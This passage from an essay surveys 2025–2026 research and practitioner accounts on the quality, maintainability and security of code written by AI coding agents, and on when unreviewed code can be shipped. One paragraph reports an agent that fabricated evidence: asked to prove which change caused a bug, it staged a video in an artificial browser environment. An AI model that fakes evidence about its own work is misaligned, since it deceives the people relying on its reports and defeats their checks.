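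In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines as expected, but the extra output was gone after two months. The decline in quality lasted longer. SonarQube warnings rose by 30% on average, and cognitive complexity, SonarQube's measure of how hard code is to follow, rose by 42%. Both were still elevated six months after adoption.

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) repeated the analysis for agents that submit whole pull requests, such as Codex, Claude Code and Devin, using data up to November 2025. It separated projects that had already used an AI code editor from those where the agent was the first visible AI tool.

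| Projects | Number | Lines added | Warnings | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted Cursor | 806 | +29% | +30% | +42% |
| Adopted an agent as their first AI tool | 401 | +77% | +18% | +35% |
| Adopted an agent after an AI editor | 117 | −6% (could be chance) | +19% (could be chance) | +43% |

These figures may show worse code or just more of it. SonarQube adds up complexity over the whole program, so a program that doubles in size without getting messier scores about twice as high. When He and colleagues adjusted for how quickly each project's code was growing, Cursor had no clear effect on warnings, and its effect on complexity shrank to about 9%. A large part of the increase therefore came from writing more code, and a smaller part from code that was more tangled for its size.

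The 117 projects that already had an AI editor seem to contradict this, because their complexity rose by 43% although they added no more code than similar projects. But the agent can't have caused all of that increase, because their complexity was already significantly higher than expected two months before the first agent-written pull request.

Projects in the Cursor study whose complexity rose tended to add less code afterwards, which is consistent with messy code slowing later work. But that slowdown can't explain why the early burst of speed disappeared, because the researchers estimate that complexity would have had to rise by about 300% to cancel out the gain from Cursor. They think many developers tried the tool, got frustrated and stopped using it. Projects did keep adding more code in months when people were still editing their Cursor settings.

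Speed gains have lasted longer in at least one company. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) followed Microsoft's rollout of Claude Code and GitHub Copilot's command-line agent early that year. Engineers who adopted them merged about 24% more pull requests, and the gain held steady for four months. Microsoft owns GitHub Copilot, and the paper does not establish whether the extra work produced better software.

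The evidence on overall program design is more reassuring. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) compared 74 Java projects that adopted agents with 77 that didn't. It counted architectural smells, which are structural problems between the parts of a program. The most common is a cycle, where several packages depend on each other and none can easily be changed alone. In the six months after adoption, the adopters' code grew by 12.8% relative to the other projects, but the number of smells barely changed (+1.1%, a difference well within what chance could produce).

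Agents in these projects added code to a structure that people had already built, while SlopCodeBench's agents had to create their own. That could explain why functions got more complex but the design did not get worse. The result is tentative, because the analysis tool failed on about a fifth of the monthly snapshots, and those failures removed 16 adopters but only 8 comparison projects from the study. Six months may also be too short for a design to deteriorate.

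The two studies of complexity aren't independent, because Hao He and Bogdan Vasilescu worked on both, with the same method and measurement tool. Both datasets end in 2025, so they cover weaker agents than the ones teams use now.

### Faults and repairs after merging

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, followed individual pieces of code instead of whole projects. They examined 302,600 commits that credit an AI tool, from 6,299 GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, and ran automatic code checkers on the changed files before and after each commit. About 9% of the commits added at least one problem. Nearly nine in ten of the problems were code smells, minor signs of poor maintainability such as an unused variable. The AI-assisted commits removed slightly more smells than they added (439,817 against 432,748), but added about 1.5 times as many security problems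 as they fixed.

About 23% of the problems were still there in the latest version of the code. The share was almost the same for problems more than nine months old (22.8%) as for those less than three months old (21.3%), which suggests that a problem nobody removes early tends to stay. In one case, Devin changed a function in a web-scraping tool called Firecrawl to use a variable that didn't exist. The function failed whenever it reached that line, so running it once would have exposed the error, but the maintainer didn't fix it until 42 days later.

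Liu and colleagues didn't check human-written commits in the same way, so their figures can't show whether agents do worse than people. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) does compare the two. It followed lines added to 182 projects between May 2025 and May 2026 until a later commit changed or deleted them. Overall, agent-written and human-written lines were changed at similar rates, but commits that repaired something, such as a bug or a security hole, replaced agent-written lines at a 46% higher rate than human-written ones. When agents wrote a larger share of a project's code in one month, the project tended to need more repairs the next month, and people did some of that work.

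The 46% depends on how researchers decide which commits are repairs. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* applied the same design to 215 other projects, and its result on repairs changed with the method of classifying commits. Rules that look for words such as "fix" in the commit message agreed poorly with human judgement, while LLMs agreed with people about as well as two people agree with each other. Xia and Miller used rules first and an LLM for unclear cases, and the resulting labels matched one author's own almost perfectly on a sample of 100 commits. Their finding may well be right for their projects, but it needs confirming in others.

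The same team found that code from closely supervised agents, mostly GitHub Copilot, lasted longer than human code by nearly every measure. For Devin, which works with less supervision, 15 of 22 analyses suggested that people changed its code sooner than human code. Only three still did after the team accounted for how often one commit changes many lines in the same project. Long survival doesn't prove quality, since people may leave code alone because it works, because nobody uses it or because they are afraid to change it.

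In August 2025, Cotroneo and colleagues compared code written by people with code from LLMs. Larsen and Moghaddam summarise the result as AI-generated code being more prone to vulnerabilities. This is evidence about how safe code is when first written, but a comparison at a single point in time can't show how code ages over months of changes.

### Security failures in vibe-coded products

Lovable is a service that builds websites from descriptions in ordinary English. In 2025 a flaw in the sites it generated received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 in an official vulnerability record, CVE-2025-48757. The sites' databases lacked adequate row-level security, the rules that control which records each visitor can see, so anyone could read users' data without logging in.

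The project's size didn't cause this mistake, because a site with a single table of customers needs these rules as much as a large one does. The platform could have protected its users by creating strict rules for every new table by default. A reviewer who knew to look for the rules could also have noticed they were missing, but many of Lovable's customers can't read code and would see a site that worked. The mistake is similar to the one in the voucher function, which never checked whose voucher it was redeeming.

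Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, looked for such flaws in 200 live web applications. They counted an application as vibe-coded if an AI tool had made the first commit and at least 90% of both the commits and the lines. They found at least one vulnerability in 91% of the applications. Of the 1,186 vulnerabilities in total, they rated about two thirds critical or high-severity. One application, a healthcare provider's platform, exposed a large amount of customer information. An attacker could also have taken full control of its server by getting it to run commands.

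The 91% has no comparison group because the researchers didn't audit similar applications written by people. Their definition also depends on who wrote the code, not on whether anyone read it, so some of these developers may have reviewed everything. But the most common faults they found, such as missing checks on who may see what, are ones that a reviewer with some security training would look for first.

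Larger applications had more vulnerabilities in total but fewer for their size. The rate fell from 0.85 per 1,000 lines in the small applications to 0.22 in the largest. If the flaws came mainly from accumulated mess, the rate should have risen with size. The fall fits better with flaws that come from a fixed set of security decisions every application has to get right, such as how people log in and who can read the database. The AI auditors also probably missed more in the larger programs, which could explain part of the fall. *Vibe Coding in Practice*, a 2025 paper, adds limited evidence that small programs have these flaws too. It describes an automated security scan of seven vibe-coded prototypes of 500 to 6,000 lines, which found missing login checks and passwords or keys written directly into the code.

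Deng, Fan and Meng found these faults without having to read whole programs. They ran four AI audits on each application, which together took about 39 minutes of computing time on average. After removing duplicates, they had 2,125 possible vulnerabilities, and an agent and two researchers then confirmed 56% of them. A developer who ran the same audits before launch would have found many of the flaws, along with a lot of false alarms. Better prompts and a harness with added security checks reduced the number of flaws, but neither removed them all.

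### What two developers found in their own code

Lalit Maganti maintains a database query language that Google uses internally. He had wanted better tools for the database SQLite for eight years, and in January 2026 he tried to vibe-code them with Claude Code. After most of a month he had a working parser, a formatter and more than 500 tests. When he finally read the code in detail, he found that "the codebase was complete spaghetti" (*Eight years of wanting, three months of building with AI*, 2026). Functions were in unrelated files, some files ran to several thousand lines, and he didn't understand large parts of the code.

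He threw it away and started again, mostly in Rust. This time he made the design decisions himself, reviewed every change and reorganised the code after each large batch. He released a first version in mid-March, after about 250 hours of work over the three months.

The second attempt took about six weeks, not much longer than the one he discarded. That suggests careful review needn't make a project of this kind much slower. But he knew far more about the problem the second time and could reuse a working prototype and many tests. His tests had also given him false confidence. Several times he thought of a new case and realised that the design of a whole component was wrong.

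Dave Thomas, co-author of *The Pragmatic Programmer*, had a similar experience even though he reviewed the agent's changes as he went. He had Claude add features to a drawing tool he had written by hand over about eight years. His post *Failing Faster* describes a week of rapid progress, then a week in which new features took longer and broke old ones. When he read through the code, he found duplicated logic, local fixes for general problems and "many, many special cases". The code had reached that state after 18 hours of work over five evenings. He stopped adding features and began cleaning up the code. He doesn't report having to rewrite the project.

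Thomas's experience shows a limit of reviewing one change at a time. Each diff can look reasonable while the program fills up with near-copies, because the earlier copies aren't in the diff. To notice them, the reviewer has to remember the rest of the program or search it. Thomas and Maganti both concluded that the code needed regular reorganising, and the programs in SlopCodeBench needed it too.

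Two accounts can't show how common these problems are, and people are more likely to write about a dramatic month than an uneventful one. Willison shared Maganti's post in April 2026 and called it one of his favourite long pieces on agentic engineering.

Surveys could reach more typical projects, but most of them measure opinion, and many have a sponsor with something to sell. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) covers a survey that the research firm Coleman Parkes ran for Undo, which sells debugging tools. According to the survey, agents have sped up writing code and moved the main bottleneck to debugging, understanding and maintaining it. This conclusion is plausible, but it helps Undo's business and rests on what respondents believe about their code, not on measurements of it.

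GitClear, which sells code analytics, analyzed millions of changed lines and reported that AI-assisted code gets revised more often. But its figures are totals across many projects, so they can't show how many of the revised lines were written by AI.

### Less review, or a different kind of team?

Xia and Miller found that agent-written code needed more upkeep, relative to human code, in projects that merged more changes without review. Each extra 10 percentage points of unreviewed changes went with about 6% more upkeep. At that rate, a project that reviewed half of its changes would have about a third more upkeep than one that reviewed all of them.

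This is the most direct evidence from real projects that review helps, but teams that review less may also have fewer tests, less experience, tighter deadlines or weaker models, any of which could lead to more repairs. Xia and Miller found that projects with weaker tests and more technical debt also tended to need more upkeep, although neither link was statistically significant. GitHub's records also don't reliably show who has read the code, because a developer working alone may check every line without leaving a review, and a colleague may approve 2,000 lines after looking for only a minute.

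Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) faced the same difficulty in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, which studied another sign of careful practice. They went back to the projects that had adopted an agent as their first AI tool and divided them by whether the team had committed instructions for AI tools, such as a file of coding rules.

| Instructions for AI tools | Projects | Lines added | Warnings | Complexity |
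|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 214 | +48% | +24% | +53% |
| Some | 182 | +69% | +14% | +27% |

The projects with instructions added more code, yet their complexity rose about half as much. The instructions may not have caused this difference. Fewer than 4% of the second group had committed any instructions before the month they adopted the agent, so some teams may have written them in response to problems. Across the wider sample, projects with instructions were also much more active, with a median of 389 pull requests against 87. Their teams may have reviewed and tested more carefully, or used better models.

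The difference in complexity could also be partly luck. A rough calculation from the standard errors gives a nearly one in five chance of a gap this large even if instructions made no difference. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues present the result as a hypothesis to test, and they still recommend committing a rules file, which takes little effort.

The repository studies couldn't separate the effect of review from the kind of team that does it, because they used records of what teams had already chosen to do. To separate the two, researchers would have to choose at random which of a project's agent-written changes get a careful review, then follow all of the changes for months.

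## When is it reasonable to ship code nobody has read?

No study has yet isolated how much careful reading improves AI-written code, so developers have to rely on judgement when deciding whether to skip it. *The end of manual code review?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cites a survey of 500 engineering leaders in which 57% still required a person to review every line of AI-generated code. It also quotes Kirill Skrygan, head of the programming-tools company JetBrains, who expects that in two years hardly any engineering organisation will review code by hand.

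### Private tools and other people's software

In 2025 Willison drew a firm line based on who a bug could hurt. He told beginners to limit vibe coding to low-stakes projects, where a bug couldn't lose anyone money, damage their reputation or do worse harm, and to check with somebody more experienced before sharing a program. He restated the rule in May 2026, saying that a personal tool was fine if its bugs hurt only its owner, but that vibe coding software for other people was "grossly irresponsible".

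A personal tool can still do damage. Willison's 2025 warnings include programs that handle passwords or private data, flood someone else's website with requests, or call a paid service with no billing limit, which had cost some people thousands of dollars. A 50-line program can do any of these. Unread code also takes up colleagues' time, and in March 2026 Willison told developers not to submit pull requests they hadn't reviewed themselves.

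The rule assumes that reading the code protects the other people. Haddad disputes this in *No, I Don't Read My Code*. She can't say which functions her own program calls, and she asks what developers wanted from reading code and whether there are now better ways to get it. It's a fair question, given how many bugs reviewers miss. But people have to know what the better ways are, and the Lovable customers whose databases were open to anyone evidently didn't. Angel (2026) replies to Haddad in *The AI Tarpit* that not reading the code makes sense for a prototype or a data visualisation, but that it's hard to notice when this has turned into losing control.

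### How the line blurred

By May 2026 Willison himself had stopped reading every line of his production code. His example was a routine part of a web service that runs a database query and returns the results. He was confident that Claude Code would get this right and write good tests and documentation for it, but he felt guilty about using code he hadn't reviewed. He compared this to his time as an engineering manager at larger companies. If another team offered a service for resizing images, he would read its documentation, start using it, and look at the code only if something went wrong.

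Willison also gave two objections to his own comparison. Claude Code, unlike a team of people, has no professional reputation to protect and can't take responsibility for its work. And every time unchecked code turns out to be right, the developer becomes more likely to trust the agent at the wrong moment. He calls this the normalization of deviance, sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for how NASA got used to warning signs before the Challenger disaster.

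Some arithmetic supports the second objection. Suppose an agent has written 100 such pieces of code with no known fault. An agent that gets 3% of them wrong would still get 100 in a row right about 5% of the time, so the record can't rule out a failure rate close to 3%. At that rate, the next 1,000 pieces would include about 30 faulty ones. The record also leaves out faults nobody has noticed. The voucher function that never checked whose voucher it was redeeming would have counted as a success until a customer used someone else's voucher.

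The image service also differs from unread code in that somebody on the other team presumably understands it and can repair it. When an agent wrote the code and nobody has read it, the person who finds a fault can only ask an agent to fix it. That may be enough for a resizer, where a bad image is easy to see and a slow repair does little harm. *PR review when everyone has LLMs* (2026) takes a middle position, that the code is the "ground truth" and developers still need some connection to it to act responsibly, at least in 2026.

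Willison's practice still depends on the stakes. He maintains Datasette, an open-source tool for publishing databases on the web. In September 2026, after an outsider reported security problems, Willison and his colleague Alex Garcia had three models audit the program, then spent almost a week writing and reviewing the fixes. For most of the problems, one person produced a test that exposed the fault and the other produced the fix, so both people looked at each problem.

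### Checking without reading

In August, Willison (2026) went further and wrote that reading every line had never been the most effective way to check a change. He had described an alternative the previous December in *Your job is to deliver code you have proven to work* (Willison, 2025), which asks developers to see the change work themselves and then add an automated test that fails if someone removes the change. A test that passes with or without the change doesn't show that the change works. He considers both steps compulsory, and says it is the human's job to provide accountability because a computer can never be held accountable.

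In *Agentic Code Quality* (2026), Addy Osmani, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, makes the fullest case for replacing most reading with automatic checks. He argues that quality now depends on the constraints a team puts around its agents, including tests, security scans, limits on complexity and rules about how the parts of a program may use each other. He says these should run while the agent works, not just at the end, so that it can correct itself. If agents produce changes faster than the checks can handle, the team has to expand the checking, slow the agents down or accept lower quality.

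One of his constraints, mutation testing, checks the tests. A tool makes small deliberate errors in the program and runs the tests. In the voucher function, it might change "more than 0 uses left" to "at least 0". If every test still passes, the tests don't cover that rule. This is a good way to catch weak tests that an agent has written for its own code. But the tool can only alter lines that exist, so it wouldn't reveal that the voucher function has no ownership check.

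In a later essay, *The Code Nobody Reads*, Osmani (2026) argues that a team can stop reading code sooner when unread work is easy to check and a missed fault is easy to reverse. Every change still needs some kind of review and a person who owns the decision to ship it. He cites a retrospective analysis in which Anthropic estimated that AI review could have stopped about a third of the bugs that had caused incidents on its claude.ai site. The old process had missed all of those bugs, so catching a third is a real gain, but by that estimate about two thirds would still have reached users. Osmani acknowledges that he isn't neutral, since he helps build a tool that writes code.

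Dan Luu, a software engineer with no such product to sell, makes at least as strong a claim. In *Agentic coding notes from Galapogos Island*, he reports seeing a workflow with heavy testing and no review produce much higher quality than any workflow that relied on review. This is one engineer's experience, and he says that a decade at a company with unusually suitable testing habits has biased him.

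Luu also describes an agent that faked evidence. He had asked it to find the change that introduced a bug, and after several wrong answers it named a plausible change. When he asked for proof, it made a convincing video of the feature working before that change and failing after it. He then tried to reproduce the bug by hand and found that the agent had staged the video in an artificial browser environment. A check is much weaker when the agent can produce the evidence itself.

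The best counterexample to the case for constraints is a project that had plenty of them, described in *Let's talk about LLMs* (2026) by James Bennett, a web developer and sceptic about coding with LLMs. The internet company Cloudflare had agents rebuild Next.js, a popular framework for making websites. One agent reviewed each change, another addressed the review comments, and people apparently did some review as well. The first public release still couldn't run the basic Next.js application and had security holes.

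According to a security report that Bennett quotes, the team listed the features it wanted and copied the original tests for each. Middleware is the code that handles a request before the page does. The team left out a test of what happens when a middleware file lacks a required part, thinking other tests already covered middleware. An agent can meet every constraint it is given and still produce an unsafe program if nobody knew which constraint was missing.

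In a post that Willison quoted in September 2026, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, says production code written by Claude should meet a higher bar than human-written code. Anthropic's checks include many tests, daily fuzzing, and automated reviews and refactoring. Without such checks, he warns, a team can end up with messy code that is hard to maintain.

### Understanding as the requirement

Some developers want more than proof that the code works. Brasil (2026), in *When I reject AI code even if it works*, refuses working code if he can't explain the approach in his own words, or if the change is bigger than the problem. More often than not, he throws away everything the agent wrote on a big task and starts again. He says the model is no better in the second session, but he has had time to understand the problem and can steer the model. For him, a change he can't explain is a sign that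 he hasn't yet worked out what he wants.

Peter Naur made the classic case for this view in his 1985 essay *Programming as Theory Building*. He argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of how the program fits the world, which neither the code nor its documentation can fully convey. When the people who have that understanding leave, he thought it better to write the program again than to revive it. *In defense of understanding the theory of the program* (2026) defends Naur against Sean Goedecke, an engineer who thinks that a newcomer can recover a lost understanding and that developers sometimes have to work without one. If Goedecke is right, a team that ships unread code can wait until something breaks and study the code then. On Naur's view, that may be too late, and the team should expect to rewrite the program, as Lalit Maganti did with his vibe-coded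 SQLite tools.

However, reading finished changes may be a poor way to build understanding. In *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code* (2026), Rachel Laycock, the chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, argues that engineers should understand "systems, not diffs", and that teams should design together and work in pairs before anyone instructs an agent. She would keep human review for exceptions, such as changes that cross a security boundary, could damage much of the system, or don't inspire confidence in the team.

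A 2013 Microsoft study that Osmani cites supports Brasil's and Laycock's arguments about equally. Developers said they reviewed code mainly to find defects, but only 14% of the 570 classified comments were about defects. Most of the others shared context, taught something or suggested a better approach. AI reviewers that catch bugs therefore replace only a small part of human review, and a team that drops human review needs other ways to share context, teach and suggest better approaches.

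Bennett's scepticism is based on a related idea from Fred Brooks, who thought the hard part of software was specifying, designing and testing a set of interlocking concepts, not writing them down as code. Brooks also suggested that five sixths of the time on a software task goes on work other than coding. If so, an agent that made coding instantaneous would get the task done only 1.2 times as fast.

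The Bun port came in May 2026, a month after Bennett wrote, and was far more than 1.2 times as fast as Sumner estimated three engineers would be. But the old Bun program had already settled nearly all the questions that Brooks considered hard, so the port doesn't refute him. His limit is more plausible for new software.

Bennett is most worried about people who can't program. Advocates say that coding with LLMs takes considerable skill and also that anyone can do it, and he thinks these claims contradict each other. The case he fears most is a program that seems to work for someone in a field with strict confidentiality rules, but whose faults appear much later, perhaps through a data breach. Better models may reduce this problem, but someone who doesn't know a rule exists won't ask the agent to follow it.

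### Will better models settle the question?

Thorsten Ball, who builds coding agents at Amp, calls code review "already dead" in *What I believe about the future of software development* (2026). He expects that people will soon be unable to find a fault in a model's code in any reasonable time, so they will review the system and how its parts fit together instead of individual lines. He describes a model that wrote 900 lines of code for an Arduino, a small programmable circuit board. The code compiled without an error and ran perfectly, and he expects 900 lines to be a trivial amount in future.

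Ball goes further, arguing that programmers call code good mostly because people find it easy to work with, and that people won't be the ones changing most code. If so, the structural decay that SlopCodeBench measures may not matter. He predicts that most bugs will come from asking for the wrong thing.

Some evidence supports his view. AI reviewers have quickly become better at finding known bugs, and in SWE-Maintain agents built on their own working code about as well as on the developers' code. But on SlopCodeBench, the share of checkpoints that agents pass in full has barely changed since GPT-5.5. Nobody has yet tested whether very large programs stay workable when only agents change them. The Arduino program shows little about software with hidden behaviour, because Ball could see whether the device worked.

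Ball and Bennett both think that deciding what to build will remain the hard part, so reading code may still be useful even if agents stop making coding errors. An agent could write exactly the voucher function its user requested, with no mistakes, and still let customers spend each other's vouchers because the request never mentioned ownership. Someone reading the function might notice the omission. They might also notice it without reading any code, by asking the agent to list who can redeem which voucher. Ball's prediction is most convincing for teams that would ask that question.

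People also have to keep their instructions consistent. Skrygan says agents can follow rules about how a system must work, but maintaining those rules can't be automatic. When two JetBrains employees gave one agent contradictory instructions, it told them to resolve the difference before it would continue.

Even people who have stopped reading code make exceptions or build substitutes. Bronsdon (2026), in *My Robot Army*, tells readers to stop looking at diffs unless they work on truly critical or life-threatening systems. Martin (2026), in *Human PR Review Is Next*, says it isn't yet safe to stop. He has stopped anyway, as a deliberate constraint, and is replacing review with tests, guardrails and monitoring. Ball expects the change to take a generation.

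### Three invented cases

The positions conflict less when applied to particular programs. Osmani (2026) notes in *Agentic Code Review* that a solo developer with no users and a team with a ten-year-old application are solving different problems. The three programs below and all their figures are invented. The reading times assume the careful speed of 150 lines an hour.

| | Photo sorter, 300 lines | Van-booking tool, 5,000 lines | Payment service, 100,000 lines |
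|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the faults | Its owner | 40 colleagues | Customers and shops |
| Expected life | A few runs | Several years | Ten years or more |
| What a computer can check | Every photo is still there, unchanged | No van has two bookings at once | Every payment matches the bank's records |
| Likely growth | None | Several times its size | Continuous |
| Time to read it once | 2 hours | 33 hours | 667 hours |
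| Reasonable reading | None | Access rules and overall design | All code that can move money or reveal card details |

The photo sorter moves one person's 20,000 photos into folders by date. The worst it could do is delete or overwrite some of them. The owner can run it on a copy and use a second short script to compare the photos before and after. That checks every photo and takes less time than reading the sorter's 300 lines, so there is no good reason to read them.

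Suppose a club's treasurer has a 300-line script that emails overdue notices to 2,000 members. It is no longer than the photo sorter, but a mistake would reach all 2,000 people and nobody could take it back. Before sending anything, the treasurer should have the script write the messages to a file, then compare the list of recipients with the club's accounts. If the script also handles members' bank details, someone who understands code should read it.

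When the van-booking tool fails, it mostly causes inconvenience, and staff can correct a wrong booking by hand. An automatic check can generate thousands of random bookings and confirm that none of them double-books a van. But the tool also stores copies of the drivers' licences, so somebody should read the code that controls who can see what. If that code is 400 lines long, reading it takes under three hours.

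For the other 4,600 lines, the answer depends on how much the tool grows. At 5,000 lines, the office could throw the tool away and have an agent rebuild it, provided it has kept the tests and can export the bookings. By 30,000 lines, three years later, other systems may depend on details that nobody has written down, and rebuilding will be much riskier. Maintenance will also have grown. In another post that Willison quoted, the consultant James Shore writes that a team that doubles its output of code must also halve the work each line takes to maintain, or its maintenance load will grow faster than before.

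An office that expects to keep the tool should therefore have someone review the database layout and the longest functions before each large addition, and should run separate agent sessions to tidy the code. If it plans to replace the tool in six months, it can skip both, but someone still has to read the access rules.

The payment service can lose other people's money, so shipping it entirely unread is too risky. Five people could read all of it in about three and a half weeks. A payments company might well do that once, but it couldn't keep doing it as agents change the code. A better plan would be to design the service so that only a small core, perhaps 5,000 lines, can move money or see card details. Two people could each read the whole core in 33 hours, then read every later change to it.

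The team could rely on automatic checks for the remaining 95,000 lines, but only if one of those checks prevents that code from bypassing the core. If the service replaces an older one, the team can also replay past payments through both and compare the results. The size of the codebase determines how the team has to organise the work, but someone would need to read the core even if it were six lines long.

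Osmani's second cost, undoing a failure, also affects how the company should release the service. Suppose a hidden fault charges the wrong amount in one payment out of 10,000, and the company handles 200,000 payments a day. A full release would charge about 20 people the wrong amount on the first day. If the company sends only 1% of payments through the new service, the fault has a 95% chance of appearing within about 15 days, by which time it will have affected about three people. The company can refund them, as long as it has a check that catches the errors by comparing charges with the bank's records. A slow release gives much less protection against a security hole, because an attacker who finds one may copy every card number the service holds, and a refund can't undo that.
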